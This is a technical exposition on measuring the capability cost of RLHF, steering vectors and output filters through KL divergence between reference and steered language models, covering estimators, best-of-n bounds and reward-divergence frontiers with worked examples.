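# Measuring the Capability Cost of Steering a Language Model's Output Distribution

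## Output distributions, divergence and the alignment tax

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. Software draws one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a special token that marks the end of the answer. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, including the end token. Every possible answer therefore has some probability, usually a tiny one. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) defines a language model as a probability distribution over all finite strings of symbols.

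Developers rarely release a model with the distribution over answers it learned from raw text. They train it to decline dangerous requests, modify its internal computation, or block some of its outputs. Each of these interventions replaces one distribution over answers with another. The model before the intervention is the reference model, and the same model afterwards is the steered model. The intervention may also make the model less capable. For example, training a model to refuse questions about explosives might make it worse at chemistry homework, and someone deciding whether to apply that training would want to measure the damage. The statistical distance between the two distributions is a candidate measure, because it is defined for any intervention and requires no test questions.

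### How interventions change the distribution

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes a model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its computation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the basic recipe. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and train a second model, the reward model, to score answers accordingly. An algorithm samples answers from the language model, scores them, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model only approximates what people want, and a language model trained too hard against it can repeat itself, switch languages, or produce mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but badly wrong. Most implementations therefore maximize the average reward minus a penalty, which is a penalty strength times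 the KL divergence of the steered model from the reference model. This objective has an exact optimum, which is a reweighted copy of the reference distribution. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, with what they called minimal regressions on public language benchmarks.

A steering vector changes a model's output without changing its weights. As a model processes text, each layer represents the text as a long list of numbers, called activations, and some concepts seem to correspond to directions in the space of those numbers. *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) lists work on steering vectors and on a "refusal direction" among the evidence for this view. To steer the model, an engineer picks a direction, multiplies it by some strength and adds it to the activations at a chosen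 layer while the model runs. This shifts the inputs to every later layer, which changes the token probabilities. The engineer sets the strength, but the method does not set or compute the resulting divergence.

Output constraints act last, on the probabilities or on the finished text. Lambert mentions constrained decoding, which production systems use to keep a model's calls to other software in a valid format. At each step, the system sets the probability of any token that would break the format to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. Chat applications also run separate safety filters, such as Llama Guard, that intercept prompts and responses. A filter that replaces a blocked answer with a stock refusal changes the distribution of answers that reach the user without changing the model itself, so when measuring distance, the steered model must include the filter.

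### Divergence in nats

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two distributions by the ratio of the probabilities they give to the same outcome. Take the logarithm of that ratio and average it over outcomes drawn from the first distribution:

KL(P || Q) = sum over outcomes y of P(y) × ln(P(y) / Q(y))

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and one nat corresponds to a factor of e (about 2.72) in probability. The sum is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

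Suppose that a borderline question has only two possible outcomes: the model answers it or refuses. The reference model answers with probability 0.9 and refuses with probability 0.1. After safety training the steered model does each with probability 0.5. Averaging over the steered model's behaviour gives

KL(steered || reference) = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511 nats.

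This is the reverse KL, the direction in the RLHF penalty. The forward KL averages over the reference model's behaviour instead:

KL(reference || steered) = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats.

The pair of models is the same and the numbers differ, which is why a report of "the KL" is incomplete without its direction. How much the direction matters depends on how far the model has moved. Here is the same reference model against four steered models:

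| Steered model answers / refuses | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.044 | 0.037 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.511 | 0.368 |
| 0.01 / 0.99 | 2.22 | 3.82 |
| 0 / 1 | 2.30 | infinite |

Forward and reverse KL are nearly equal for a slight shift. In the bottom row, where a filter blocks the answer outright, reverse KL is only 2.30 nats, but forward KL is infinite because the reference model often gives an answer that the steered model never gives. Lambert explains that, in general, reverse KL is large when the new model puts substantial probability where the reference model put little, and forward KL is large when the new model puts little probability where the reference model put a lot. Losing an ability seems closer to the second case, at least on its face, but most RLHF training computes reverse KL.

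A real answer has hundreds of tokens, and a chain rule connects the divergence over whole answers to the divergence at each token. At every position, compare the two models' distributions over the next token, given the same text so far. Then add up the positions:

KL over answers = sum over positions n of the average, over beginnings drawn from the first distribution, of the KL between the two next-token distributions at n

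The divergence at each later token is averaged over the beginnings the steered model produces. If the first token in the example determines whether the model answers or refuses, it contributes 0.511 nats in the reverse direction. If the two models' second-token distributions then diverge by 0.2 nats after a refusal, and the models agree everywhere else, the second token adds only 0.1 nats, because the steered model refuses half the time. The total is 0.611 nats. Amini and colleagues base their method of estimating KL on this decomposition because they can easily sum over every possible next token but not over every possible answer.

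Small divergences per token add up to a large divergence over a whole answer. At 0.05 nats per token, a 200-token answer accumulates 10 nats. An answer sampled from the steered model is then, in geometric average, about 22,000 times more likely under that model than under the reference model. Whether 10 nats is a lot depends on the length of the answers, so anyone comparing two published figures has to know whether each is per response or per token. Published figures also depend on the prompts, because researchers usually average the divergence over a set of them.

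The choice of reference model also affects the measured KL divergence. Lambert notes that in RLHF the reference is most often the instruction-tuned model, though it can be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so if one round of training moves a model 5 nats and the next moves it 5 more, its divergence from the original model can be more than 10 nats.

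### What "alignment tax" has meant

The term "alignment tax" was in use before anyone had measured the tax in language models. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the phrase to an August 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk. *pop culture alignment research and taxes* gives the same origin. Christiano had in mind a tension between an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants and one that is competent, and described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment." Arbital's older *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* discussed the tax in terms of time. It put forward the proposition that a careful project would need at least 50 percent longer, or two years longer, than a rival that took every shortcut.

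Papers on language models often cite Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, for the term "alignment tax". They added a measurement of the tax. Their intervention was only a long prompt containing fourteen invented conversations with a polite and helpful assistant, so they could run the same tests with and without it. On programming problems, the prompt hurt small models and helped the largest ones, results they reported under the heading "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses". They also warned that more intensive interventions might reduce performance more.

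The term has since broadened. LessWrong's *alignment tax* entry includes developer time, extra compute and decreased performance. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Leike, 2022) separates a performance tax, which is a regression against an unaligned baseline, from a development tax, which is the labour and money that alignment takes, and a time-to-deployment tax, which is the delay. For InstructGPT, Leike's rough guess for the development tax was 5 to 20 percent of GPT-3's development cost, and the whole pipeline took about nine months the first time.

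Leike also proposes expressing lost performance as extra compute. If a steered model needs T percent more computation per query to match its old score, the tax is T percent. If it must always draw two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100 percent. Leike's post gives a tax of 40 percent for drawing four answers on a tenth of all tasks, but counting only the three extra answers, as the first example does, would make it 30 percent. An advantage of this measure is that compute can be converted into money. However, it assumes that extra sampling can recover the lost score and that there is a way to identify the better answer. If steering removes an ability entirely, the tax has no finite value.

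More recently, *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) extended the term "alignment tax" to side effects on a model's other values. In experiments on four language models, interventions with similar gains on their target value could shift the other values in very different patterns.

From here on, "alignment tax" means the drop in capability scores caused by an intervention made for safety or alignment. A capability score measures performance on a task the intervention was not meant to change, such as accuracy on a mathematics benchmark. The tax can be negative, meaning that scores rise, as they did for the largest models given Askell and colleagues' prompt. This definition excludes the wages of people who label answers and any delay to the project. Both matter, but neither affects a model's output distribution, so no distance between distributions could bound them.

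### From K nats to a change in score

If the divergence between a reference model and a steered model is K nats, what can we conclude about the difference between their capability scores?

The reverse KL from the reference model, K, does not by itself determine even whether a score rises or falls. Suppose the reference model answers an exam question correctly half the time. One intervention raises that to 0.9 and another lowers it to 0.1. Both have a reverse KL of 0.368 nats from the reference model, but the scores move 40 points in opposite directions. A third intervention might shift the model from an even split between two correct phrasings to a 0.9 preference for one of them. Its reverse KL is also 0.368 nats, but the score does not change. So unless we know something else about where the probability went, K can at most limit the size of the change in score.

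Relating KL to capability cost also requires measuring both on the same prompts and against the same baseline. A training run computes KL on its training prompts, many of which may be about safety, while the capability score comes from a benchmark. A model's outputs can change a lot on one set of prompts and hardly at all on the other. The baselines can differ as well. Leike measures the performance tax against the pretrained model, whereas the KL penalty usually measures distance from the instruction-tuned model.

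A divergence budget is the largest divergence from the reference model that an intervention is allowed. People can want such a limit for quite different reasons.

Engineers mostly use a KL budget to manage training. Lambert writes of the KL distance a method has "spent", and reports that researchers watch this figure during training partly because a very large value can indicate a bug or a broken model. The penalty strength in RLHF sets how much reward is deducted per nat of KL divergence, but it doesn't cap the total, which depends on the training run. A developer who wants to limit the total has to increase the penalty or stop training early. A budget used this way succeeds if training stays stable and the gains in reward are real, but it doesn't guarantee that the model keeps its mathematical ability.

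A guarantee would limit how many points any model within K nats of the reference model can lose. Young comes closest to this, but on strong assumptions. Young assumes that an intervention shifts the activations at one layer by a vector δ, and that each capability changes in proportion to the component of δ along that capability's own direction. For small shifts, the KL divergence is roughly ½δᵀFδ, where the matrix F (the Fisher information) describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to a shift in each direction. If the sensitivity is equal in all directions, a cap on KL becomes a cap B on the length of δ, and no capability, in suitably scaled units, can change by more than B. Since the divergence grows with the square of the length, quadrupling the nats only doubles the permitted change. Young can drop the assumption of equal sensitivity by changing coordinates. The assumption of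 linearity is harder to drop, and it is least plausible for large interventions, where a guarantee would be most useful. A guarantee could also be true but useless, if the loss it permits is far greater than any that occurs.

The remaining use of K is to predict capability loss, as in "interventions of this size have usually lowered scores by about two points". Such a forecast can be wrong in some cases if it is right often enough to plan with. This use needs less theoretical justification but places more demands on the data, because the relation between K and capability loss has to hold for the new intervention as well as for those that supplied the data. There is some reason to doubt that it will, because Lambert notes that reinforcement learning algorithms that change the weights use much more KL than best-of-n, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. A curve fitted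 to one method may therefore predict the other poorly.

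## Measuring how far an intervention moves the model

Training logs often supply K as a by-product, because the RLHF penalty requires an estimate of it. But Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a course on post-training, lists recent recipes that drop the penalty, including those for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and K3, which use no reference model at all. Steering vectors and filters never produced such a log in the first place. In these cases someone has to measure the divergence separately, in five steps:

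1. Choose a set of prompts.
2. Choose the direction of the KL divergence.
3. Sample answers to the prompts, from the steered model for reverse KL or from the reference model for forward KL.
4. Score the answers under both models: give each model the prompt and the answer so far, and record the log-probability of the token that actually came next.
5. Subtract one model's log-probabilities from the other's, add up the differences over each answer, and average over answers and prompts.

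### Prompts, direction and sampling

The prompts can change the result more than anything else. Suppose safety training moves a model by 10 nats per answer on dangerous requests and by 0.1 nats on everything else. If 5 percent of the prompts are dangerous requests, the average is 0.6 nats. If half are, it is 5 nats. Neither average describes any single prompt, so it is better to report two figures, one for the prompts the intervention targets and one for prompts from the benchmark whose score is at stake. (Which of them predicts the loss is a separate, empirical question.)

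Formatting is part of the prompt, so if the steered model gets a chat template, the standard wrapping for a user's message, and the reference model does not, the measured divergence includes the effect of the template. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) reports such an effect in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. Before any further training, the model solved 43 percent of the problems on a mathematics benchmark without the template and 26 percent with it.

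The direction of the KL divergence determines which model to sample from. *Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020) gives a formula for estimating forward KL from the steered model's samples. The formula averages r ln r − (r − 1) over those samples, where r is the reference model's probability for an answer divided by the steered model's. This estimate is unreliable when the steered model rarely gives answers that are common in the reference model, which is when forward KL is most informative. In the earlier example, where steering cut the rate of answering from 90 percent to 1 percent, forward KL is 3.82 nats. There is a 60 percent chance that 50 samples from the steered model are all refusals, and the estimate is then 0.67 nats. Sampling from the reference model avoids this problem because that model still gives the answers that the steered model has nearly lost.

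The samples must also come from the distribution being scored. If an engineer samples at a low temperature, which concentrates probability on the likeliest tokens, but scores at the standard temperature, the result is not the KL divergence at either temperature. The same problem arises when scoring text that neither model generated. According to the PyTorch documentation for *k3_kl_token_estimate*, the function's output on such text is still a nonnegative divergence but no longer estimates KL in either direction.

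### Estimators

The plain log-ratio, usually called K1, is the definition of reverse KL applied to one sampled answer:

K1 = ln(steered probability / reference probability) = −ln r

K1 is unbiased, meaning that its average over many samples is the true KL. However, a single value can be negative, which the true KL never is, and the values scatter widely. Schulman's low-variance alternative, K3, adds r − 1:

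K3 = r − 1 − ln r

The extra term averages zero over the steered model's samples, so K3 is unbiased too. It tends to be low when K1 is high, which cancels much of the scatter, and K3 is never negative. Schulman had earlier used K2 = ½(ln r)², which is biased. In the running example, where the reference model answers with probability 0.9 and the steered model with probability 0.5, the true reverse KL is 0.511 nats and the estimators give:

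| Estimator | If the sample is an answer | If it is a refusal | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | −0.588 | 1.609 | 0.511 | 1.10 |
| K2 | 0.173 | 1.295 | 0.734 | 0.56 |
| K3 | 0.212 | 0.809 | 0.511 | 0.30 |

Reducing the standard error to 0.01 nats takes about 12,000 samples with K1 and about 900 with K3. K3's advantage is larger when the distributions are closer. Schulman compared two normal distributions with a true KL of 0.005 and found that the standard deviation was 20 times the true value for K1 and 1.4 times for K3. At a true KL of 0.5, it was 2 times the true value for K1 and 1.7 times for K3.

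K3 can be much worse than K1 when computed on whole answers. Amini and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to write positive film reviews and measured its reverse KL on 512 prompts, each the first few words of a review. With one sampled answer per prompt, K1 gave 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, while K3 gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. K3 did worse because of rare samples, often negative reviews, that were far more probable under the original model than under the fine-tuned one. For these samples r is enormous, so a few of them dominate the average. Shah and colleagues compute K3 at each token and sum the results, which usually keeps r much closer to 1. Even then, K3 comes out too low when a filter blocks outputs entirely, because it is correct only if the steered model gives some probability to everything the reference model might produce. K1 remains correct in this case.

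Where both models' full next-token distributions are available, the estimator that Amini and colleagues propose is a better choice than K1 or K3. It samples answers and applies the chain rule to them, summing exactly over the vocabulary at each position. Amini and colleagues prove that it is unbiased, never negative and never noisier than K1. In the film-review test it cut the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11, about as much as doubling the number of samples would. The remaining noise comes from which answers the model happened to sample. The sum adds little computation, because a model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary anyway. But it requires both models' full distributions at each position, whereas K1 and K3 need only two numbers per token from each model, as Amos (2026) points out in *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions*.

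Amos mainly discusses rounding error, which matters for gentle interventions. When two models are nearly identical, their log-probabilities can round to the same value, so subtracting them gives zero. In 32-bit arithmetic this can erase a log-ratio of 10⁻⁸, which hardly matters, but the errors are larger in the 16-bit formats that language models often use. Amos recommends subtracting the models' raw scores before normalizing them. Running the whole procedure with the reference model in both roles is a simple check, since any divergence this produces is error. If a steered model's K is no larger than that error, the model has not measurably moved.

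### Measurement and training loss

K1 and K3 are both sound measurements, at least token by token, but training cannot simply minimize either one. Training needs a gradient, the direction in which to adjust the weights, and software usually computes it by differentiating the estimate while holding the sampled answers fixed. This leaves out how changing the weights changes which answers the model samples.

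Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that minimizing K1 reduces the probability of whichever answer the model sampled. On average these reductions cancel exactly, so the penalty adds noise without restraining the model. Minimizing K3 does restrain the model, but it follows the gradient of forward KL, although K3 estimates reverse KL. K2 is a biased estimate of reverse KL but has the correct gradient. *EMA Policy Gradient* derives the same three results, and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) combines K3's value with K2's gradient. Tang and Munos add that for whole answers, correct gradients at each token give only part of the full gradient, because an early token affects how far the models diverge later.

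An alternative is to subtract the estimate from the reward, treating it as a fixed number. Shah and colleagues compared the two placements by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems, with penalty strengths from 0.05 to 1:

| Estimator and placement | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct for reverse KL | Stable, with higher scores than K3 in the loss |
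| K1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable at several penalty strengths |
| K3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse at every strength |
| K3 in the loss | Biased: forward KL at each token | Stable, with lower scores |

GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, made K3 in the loss common. At a penalty strength of 0.05, Qwen scored 61.3 percent on a mathematics test with K3 in the loss and 64.0 percent with K1 in the reward. On college physics, which was not in the training data, the scores were 42.9 and 50.8 percent. Averaged over physics, chemistry and biology, K1's relative advantage was 19 percent for Qwen but under 4 percent for Llama, which gained more on mathematics.

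These runs had the same stated objective and penalty strength, but their scores on an untrained subject differed by eight points. A published penalty strength is therefore a poor substitute for a measured divergence. The comparison doesn't show that the better models stayed closer to the reference model, because Shah and colleagues matched the runs on penalty strength rather than KL divergence.

### Per token or per answer

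A divergence of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over a 500-token answer. A 20-token refusal might also diverge by 5 nats, nearly all of it in the opening words. The two interventions are equally large per answer, but the refusal's divergence per token is 25 times higher. An intervention that changes the length of answers can raise one of these measures while lowering the other.

There are also two ways to compute a per-token figure. Suppose one answer has 10 tokens, another has 490, and each contributes 1 nat of divergence. Dividing the total by all 500 tokens gives 0.004 nats per token. Dividing each answer's divergence by its own length and then averaging the two results gives 0.051. Cutting off long answers makes the per-answer figure too low, because it discards any divergence beyond the cut.

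A usable report might read: "The reverse KL from the instruction-tuned model was 5.0 ± 0.2 nats per answer, or 0.010 nats per token when pooled over all tokens. Answers had a mean length of 500 tokens, and none were cut off. We sampled one answer at temperature 1 for each of 1,000 benchmark prompts, using the chat template, and computed the KL at each token with an exact sum over the vocabulary." Readers need the mean length to convert between nats per answer and nats per token.

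### Best-of-n

For best-of-n there is a formula that requires no scoring at all. The reverse KL per answer is at most

ln n − (n − 1)/n

which is 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 8.21 for n = 10,000. To see where it comes from, let u be the share of the reference model's answers that score below the chosen one. If every answer has its own reward and the model never draws the same answer twice, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for a single draw, and has density n·uⁿ⁻¹ for the best of n. The log-ratio is then ln n + (n − 1) ln u. Among best-of-n choices ln u averages −1/n, which gives the formula. The same reasoning gives a forward KL of n − 1 − ln n, or 12.2 nats for n = 16, so the choice of direction matters here as well.

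Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound, though researchers had long treated it as exact. A real model can draw the same answer more than once, and duplicates add no new options to select from. Their simplest example is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, with a higher reward for 1. However large n is, selection can at most make the output always 1, a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.84 nats at n = 16 and grows without limit as n increases.

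How loose the bound is depends on the prompt. If no answer has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With n = 16 and δ of one in a million, that is less than 0.001 nats. Long, open-ended answers easily meet this condition, but short factual ones do not. For the prompt "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found the formula well above the true value at n of about 20. They propose a tighter estimate, which uses the reference model's probability ε for the selected answer:

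(1 − ε)ⁿ × [ln n + (n − 1) ln(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + [1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ] × ln([1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ]/ε)

The estimate never exceeds the simple formula. They conjecture that its average never falls below the true KL, and tens of thousands of numerical trials are consistent with this, but they have not proved it. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) uses the estimate for n up to 10,000, where repeated answers are a more serious concern.

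### Steering vectors and closed models

The shift caused by a steering vector is easy to measure because the steered and reference models share their weights, so one copy of the model can serve as both. The engineer samples answers with the vector on, then runs the same text through the model once with the vector and once without, and computes the exact KL divergence at each position by summing over the vocabulary. The scoring run with the vector must add it at the same layer and token positions as the sampling run did, for instance only on the answer and not on the prompt. Each strength of the vector needs its own measurement. Forward KL requires a second set of answers, sampled with the vector off.

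A customer of a closed model may receive only text. Whether they can still measure K depends on what they know about the intervention. If it is best-of-n, the bound above applies. Beirami and colleagues show that if the system draws answers until one passes a reward threshold, the number of draws is enough to estimate the reverse KL. When the M-th draw is the first to pass, 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1) is an unbiased estimate. An answer accepted on the first draw counts as zero and one accepted on the fourth as 1.83 nats, and the customer averages these values over many answers.

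For training with a KL penalty, Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimate how far the ideal result would lie from the reference model, using only the reference model's answers and their rewards. Give each sampled answer the weight w = exp(reward / penalty strength). Then

KL ≈ (w-weighted average reward) / (penalty strength) − ln(average w)

In their experiments, about 1,000 answers per prompt were usually enough, though the estimate converged more slowly at large divergences. One reason is that an estimate from N answers can never exceed ln N, which is 6.9 nats for 1,000 answers. A more basic limitation is that the result describes the tilted distribution, which is the exact optimum of the penalized objective, and actual training may produce a different distribution.

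A customer who sees only the model's text and doesn't know how the provider intervened can't compute the full divergence, but can estimate a lower bound. The customer can sample both versions of the model, sort the answers into a few categories such as "complies" and "refuses", and compute the KL divergence between the category frequencies. Merging outcomes can never increase KL, so the true value is at least that large, apart from sampling error. For example, a shift from 10 to 50 percent refusals implies at least 0.511 nats. The bound doesn't capture changes in wording or reasoning, even large ones, that leave the category frequencies the same.

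## What reward a divergence budget can buy, and the rate-distortion comparison

Interventions usually aim to raise a reward, such as a rating of how safe an answer is. For any reward and divergence budget there is a maximum possible gain, and samples from the reference model are enough to estimate it before any training. A steered model that falls well short of this maximum has diverged further from the reference model than its gain in reward required. The extra divergence could reflect any change in the model's outputs, including lost abilities.

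### The best distribution for a given penalty

Take a single prompt. Let ref(y) be the probability the reference model gives to answer y, R(y) the reward for that answer, and λ the penalty strength. In these symbols, the RLHF objective for a distribution π is

(average of R under π) − λ × KL(π || ref)

The optimum is the tilted distribution:

tilted(y) = ref(y) × exp(R(y)/λ) / Z

Z is the average of exp(R/λ) over the reference model's answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one. To check that no other distribution does better, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

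R(y) = λ ln(tilted(y) / ref(y)) + λ ln Z

Substitute this into the objective. The ref terms cancel, leaving

(average of R under π) − λ × KL(π || ref) = λ ln Z − λ × KL(π || tilted)

Only the last term depends on π, and it vanishes only when π is the tilted distribution, which is therefore the unique optimum.

In the running example, where the reference model refuses a tenth of the time, let the reward be 1 for a refusal and 0 for an answer. With λ = 0.455, exp(1/λ) is 9, so tilting multiplies the odds of refusing by 9, from 1:9 to even. This gives the steered model from earlier, with a reverse KL of 0.511 nats, and raises the average reward from 0.1 to 0.5. Tilting does not change the relative odds of outputs with equal rewards. If the reference model uses one refusal phrase three times as often as another, and both get the same reward, the tilted distribution keeps that ratio.

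### From a penalty to a budget

A budget sets a limit instead of a price: maximize the average reward subject to KL(π || ref) ≤ K. The identity above solves this problem too. Because KL(π || tilted) cannot be negative, every distribution π satisfies

average of R under π ≤ λ × KL(π || ref) + λ ln Z

and the tilted distribution satisfies it with equality. Suppose that the tilted distribution for some λ has a divergence of exactly K. For any other distribution within K nats, the right-hand side is no larger, so its reward cannot be higher. As λ falls from infinity towards zero, the divergence of the tilted distribution rises smoothly from zero until only the highest-scoring answers remain. Every budget up to that point therefore has a matching penalty strength, and any budget beyond it buys nothing. In the example this happens at 2.30 nats, when the model always refuses.

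Sweeping λ thus traces the frontier, which is the highest reward achievable at each divergence. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues prove in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) that the tilted distribution solves the budgeted problem, and *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) relies on the same equivalence. The frontier applies to every method, including those without a KL penalty.

The slope of the frontier is λ, the extra reward per extra nat of divergence. λ falls as divergence grows, so each additional nat adds less reward than the one before. Multiplying all rewards and λ by ten leaves the tilted distribution unchanged, so the penalty strength λ is not comparable across reward models, though divergence is.

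With many prompts, it matters whether the budget limits the divergence on each prompt or the average across prompts. Yang and colleagues cap it on every prompt, which generally requires a different λ for each. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) caps the average, so one λ works for all prompts. The optimal policy then diverges most on prompts where divergence raises the reward most, and not at all where all answers score the same.

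### The square-root bound

Mroueh proves a simple limit on the gain, which depends on how widely the reference model's rewards vary. Let μ be the reference model's average reward. The reward is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if, for every number t,

ln(average of exp(t(R − μ)) under ref) ≤ t²σ²/2

Roughly, extreme rewards are no more common than they would be under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. In that case, any steered model with a reverse KL of K satisfies

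gain in average reward ≤ σ√(2K)

The proof starts from the inequality in the last subsection. Subtracting μ from both sides gives, for every λ,

gain ≤ λK + λ ln(average of exp((R − μ)/λ) under ref)

Setting t = 1/λ in the sub-Gaussian condition shows that the last term is at most σ²/(2λ). The gain is therefore at most λK + σ²/(2λ) for every λ. This bound is tightest at λ = σ/√(2K), where the two terms are equal and sum to σ√(2K).

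With σ = 1, a budget of 2 nats can raise the mean reward by at most 2 points, and a budget of 8 nats by at most 4. If the reference model's rewards follow a normal distribution, the tilted distribution reaches this limit exactly, and best-of-n comes close. The best of 16 draws from a normal distribution averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, while the limit at best-of-16's divergence of 1.84 nats is 1.92.

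For a reward between 0 and 1, σ = 0.5 is always a valid choice. In the running example this gives:

| Refusal rate | λ | Reverse KL (nats) | Gain in reward | Square-root bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.233 | 0.044 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.455 | 0.511 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| 0.99 | 0.147 | 2.22 | 0.89 | 1.05 |
| 1 | approaches 0 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 1.07 |

In the bottom two rows the bound exceeds 0.9, the largest gain possible, so it is uninformative. It is also easy to misuse, because σ is not the standard deviation of the reward. The standard deviation here is 0.3, and using it in the formula would give a ceiling of 0.30 at 0.511 nats, below the actual gain of 0.40. The standard deviation understates how much a model can gain by tilting toward rare high rewards, here the one refusal in ten.

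Mroueh points out that most reward models have no upper limit on their scores, so in practice we can't assume σ = 0.5 and must establish how heavy the tails are. If the tails are somewhat heavier (sub-gamma), the ceiling rises to σ√(2K) + cK, where c is a scale parameter. A better training algorithm cannot raise the ceiling, though it can be higher for a reference model that occasionally gives outstanding answers. Mroueh also shows that the forward KL gives a second ceiling when the steered model's rewards are sub-Gaussian. For the 50 percent refusal rate, where the forward KL is 0.368 nats, this ceiling is 0.43, much closer to the true gain of 0.40.

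### The exact gain

Monteiro Paes and colleagues replace the ceiling with an equality. For the tilted distribution on any prompt,

gain in average reward = λ × [KL(tilted || ref) + KL(ref || tilted)]

The proof takes two lines. Average the expression for R(y) above over the tilted distribution, which gives λ × KL(tilted || ref) + λ ln Z. Average it over the reference distribution, which gives −λ × KL(ref || tilted) + λ ln Z. The difference is the formula. In the running example it comes to 0.455 × (0.511 + 0.368) = 0.400. (Monteiro Paes and colleagues use the names "forward" and "reverse" the other way round, which makes no difference to a sum.)

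No assumption about the tails of the reward is necessary. The formula holds only at the optimum, however, and it contains divergences from a distribution that nobody has sampled. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore rewrite the gain as a covariance under the reference model. In practice, this means sampling answers from the reference model, giving each the weight w = exp(R/λ), and computing

gain ≈ (w-weighted average reward) − (ordinary average reward)

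Suppose that ten samples contain nine answers with reward 0 and one refusal with reward 1. At λ = 0.455, each answer has weight 1 and the refusal has weight 9. The weighted average reward is 9/18 = 0.5 and the ordinary average is 0.1, so the estimated gain is 0.4. The formula in the previous section gives the divergence from the same weights, so we can trace the entire frontier without any training by repeating the calculation for many values of λ.

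Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that with only 10 or 100 samples per prompt, the estimated frontier was too low and stopped too early, because the samples did not include the best answers. Comparing a training method with this frontier makes the method look more efficient than it is.

### How close real methods come

Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured several methods against this limit on two tasks. For safety, they steered Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on BeaverTails, a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. For summarization, they steered the much smaller Pythia-1B on posts from Reddit, using a dataset called TL;DR. PPO, like GRPO, is a reinforcement learning algorithm. DPO, short for direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The team tried between 13 and 18 settings of each training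 method on each task. The largest gains within the range of divergences they examined were:

| Method | Safety (BeaverTails) | Summarization (TL;DR) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated limit | 2.764 | 0.387 |
| Best-of-n | 2.722 | 0.385 |
| GRPO | 2.117 | 0.282 |
| PPO | 2.084 | 0.214 |
| DPO | 1.690 | 0.218 |

On safety, GRPO and PPO reached about three quarters of the limit and DPO about 60 percent. Monteiro Paes and colleagues report that all three methods were well below the frontier at every divergence they tested, so the same reward was possible with a smaller divergence. The summarization figure for PPO comes from a run they considered too noisy to plot. Without their two noisiest runs, that figure would be 0.187.

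The shortfall depends heavily on tuning. PPO's largest gain on safety ranged from 0.918 to 2.084 across settings, and DPO's from 0.512 to 1.690. The comparison also somewhat disadvantages DPO, because its training doesn't use the reward that the table measures. The results come from well-tuned runs on two fairly small models, so they don't rule out these algorithms doing better.

Best-of-n's near-perfect score also needs a caveat, because its agreement with the estimated limit at very weak penalties largely follows from how the limit is estimated. At those penalties, nearly all the weight falls on the highest-scoring of the 10,000 samples, so the estimated limit is close to the average reward of the best of 10,000 answers, which is what best-of-10,000 measures. The safety curve ends at 9.14 nats, just short of ln 10,000 = 9.21, the largest divergence that an estimate from 10,000 samples can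 give. The comparison at smaller n is a better test, and best-of-n lay on or near the limit there too.

Yang and colleagues offer a theoretical reason. They show that if a method stays within the budget and its reward is ε below the optimum, its distribution differs from the tilted distribution by at most ε/λ nats. At λ = 0.455, a shortfall of 0.04 allows at most 0.09 nats, so a method with nearly optimal reward must have a nearly optimal distribution. They also study answers of m tokens with a budget of δ nats per token and n = exp(mδ). As m grows, the divergence per token between best-of-n and the tilted distribution tends to zero.

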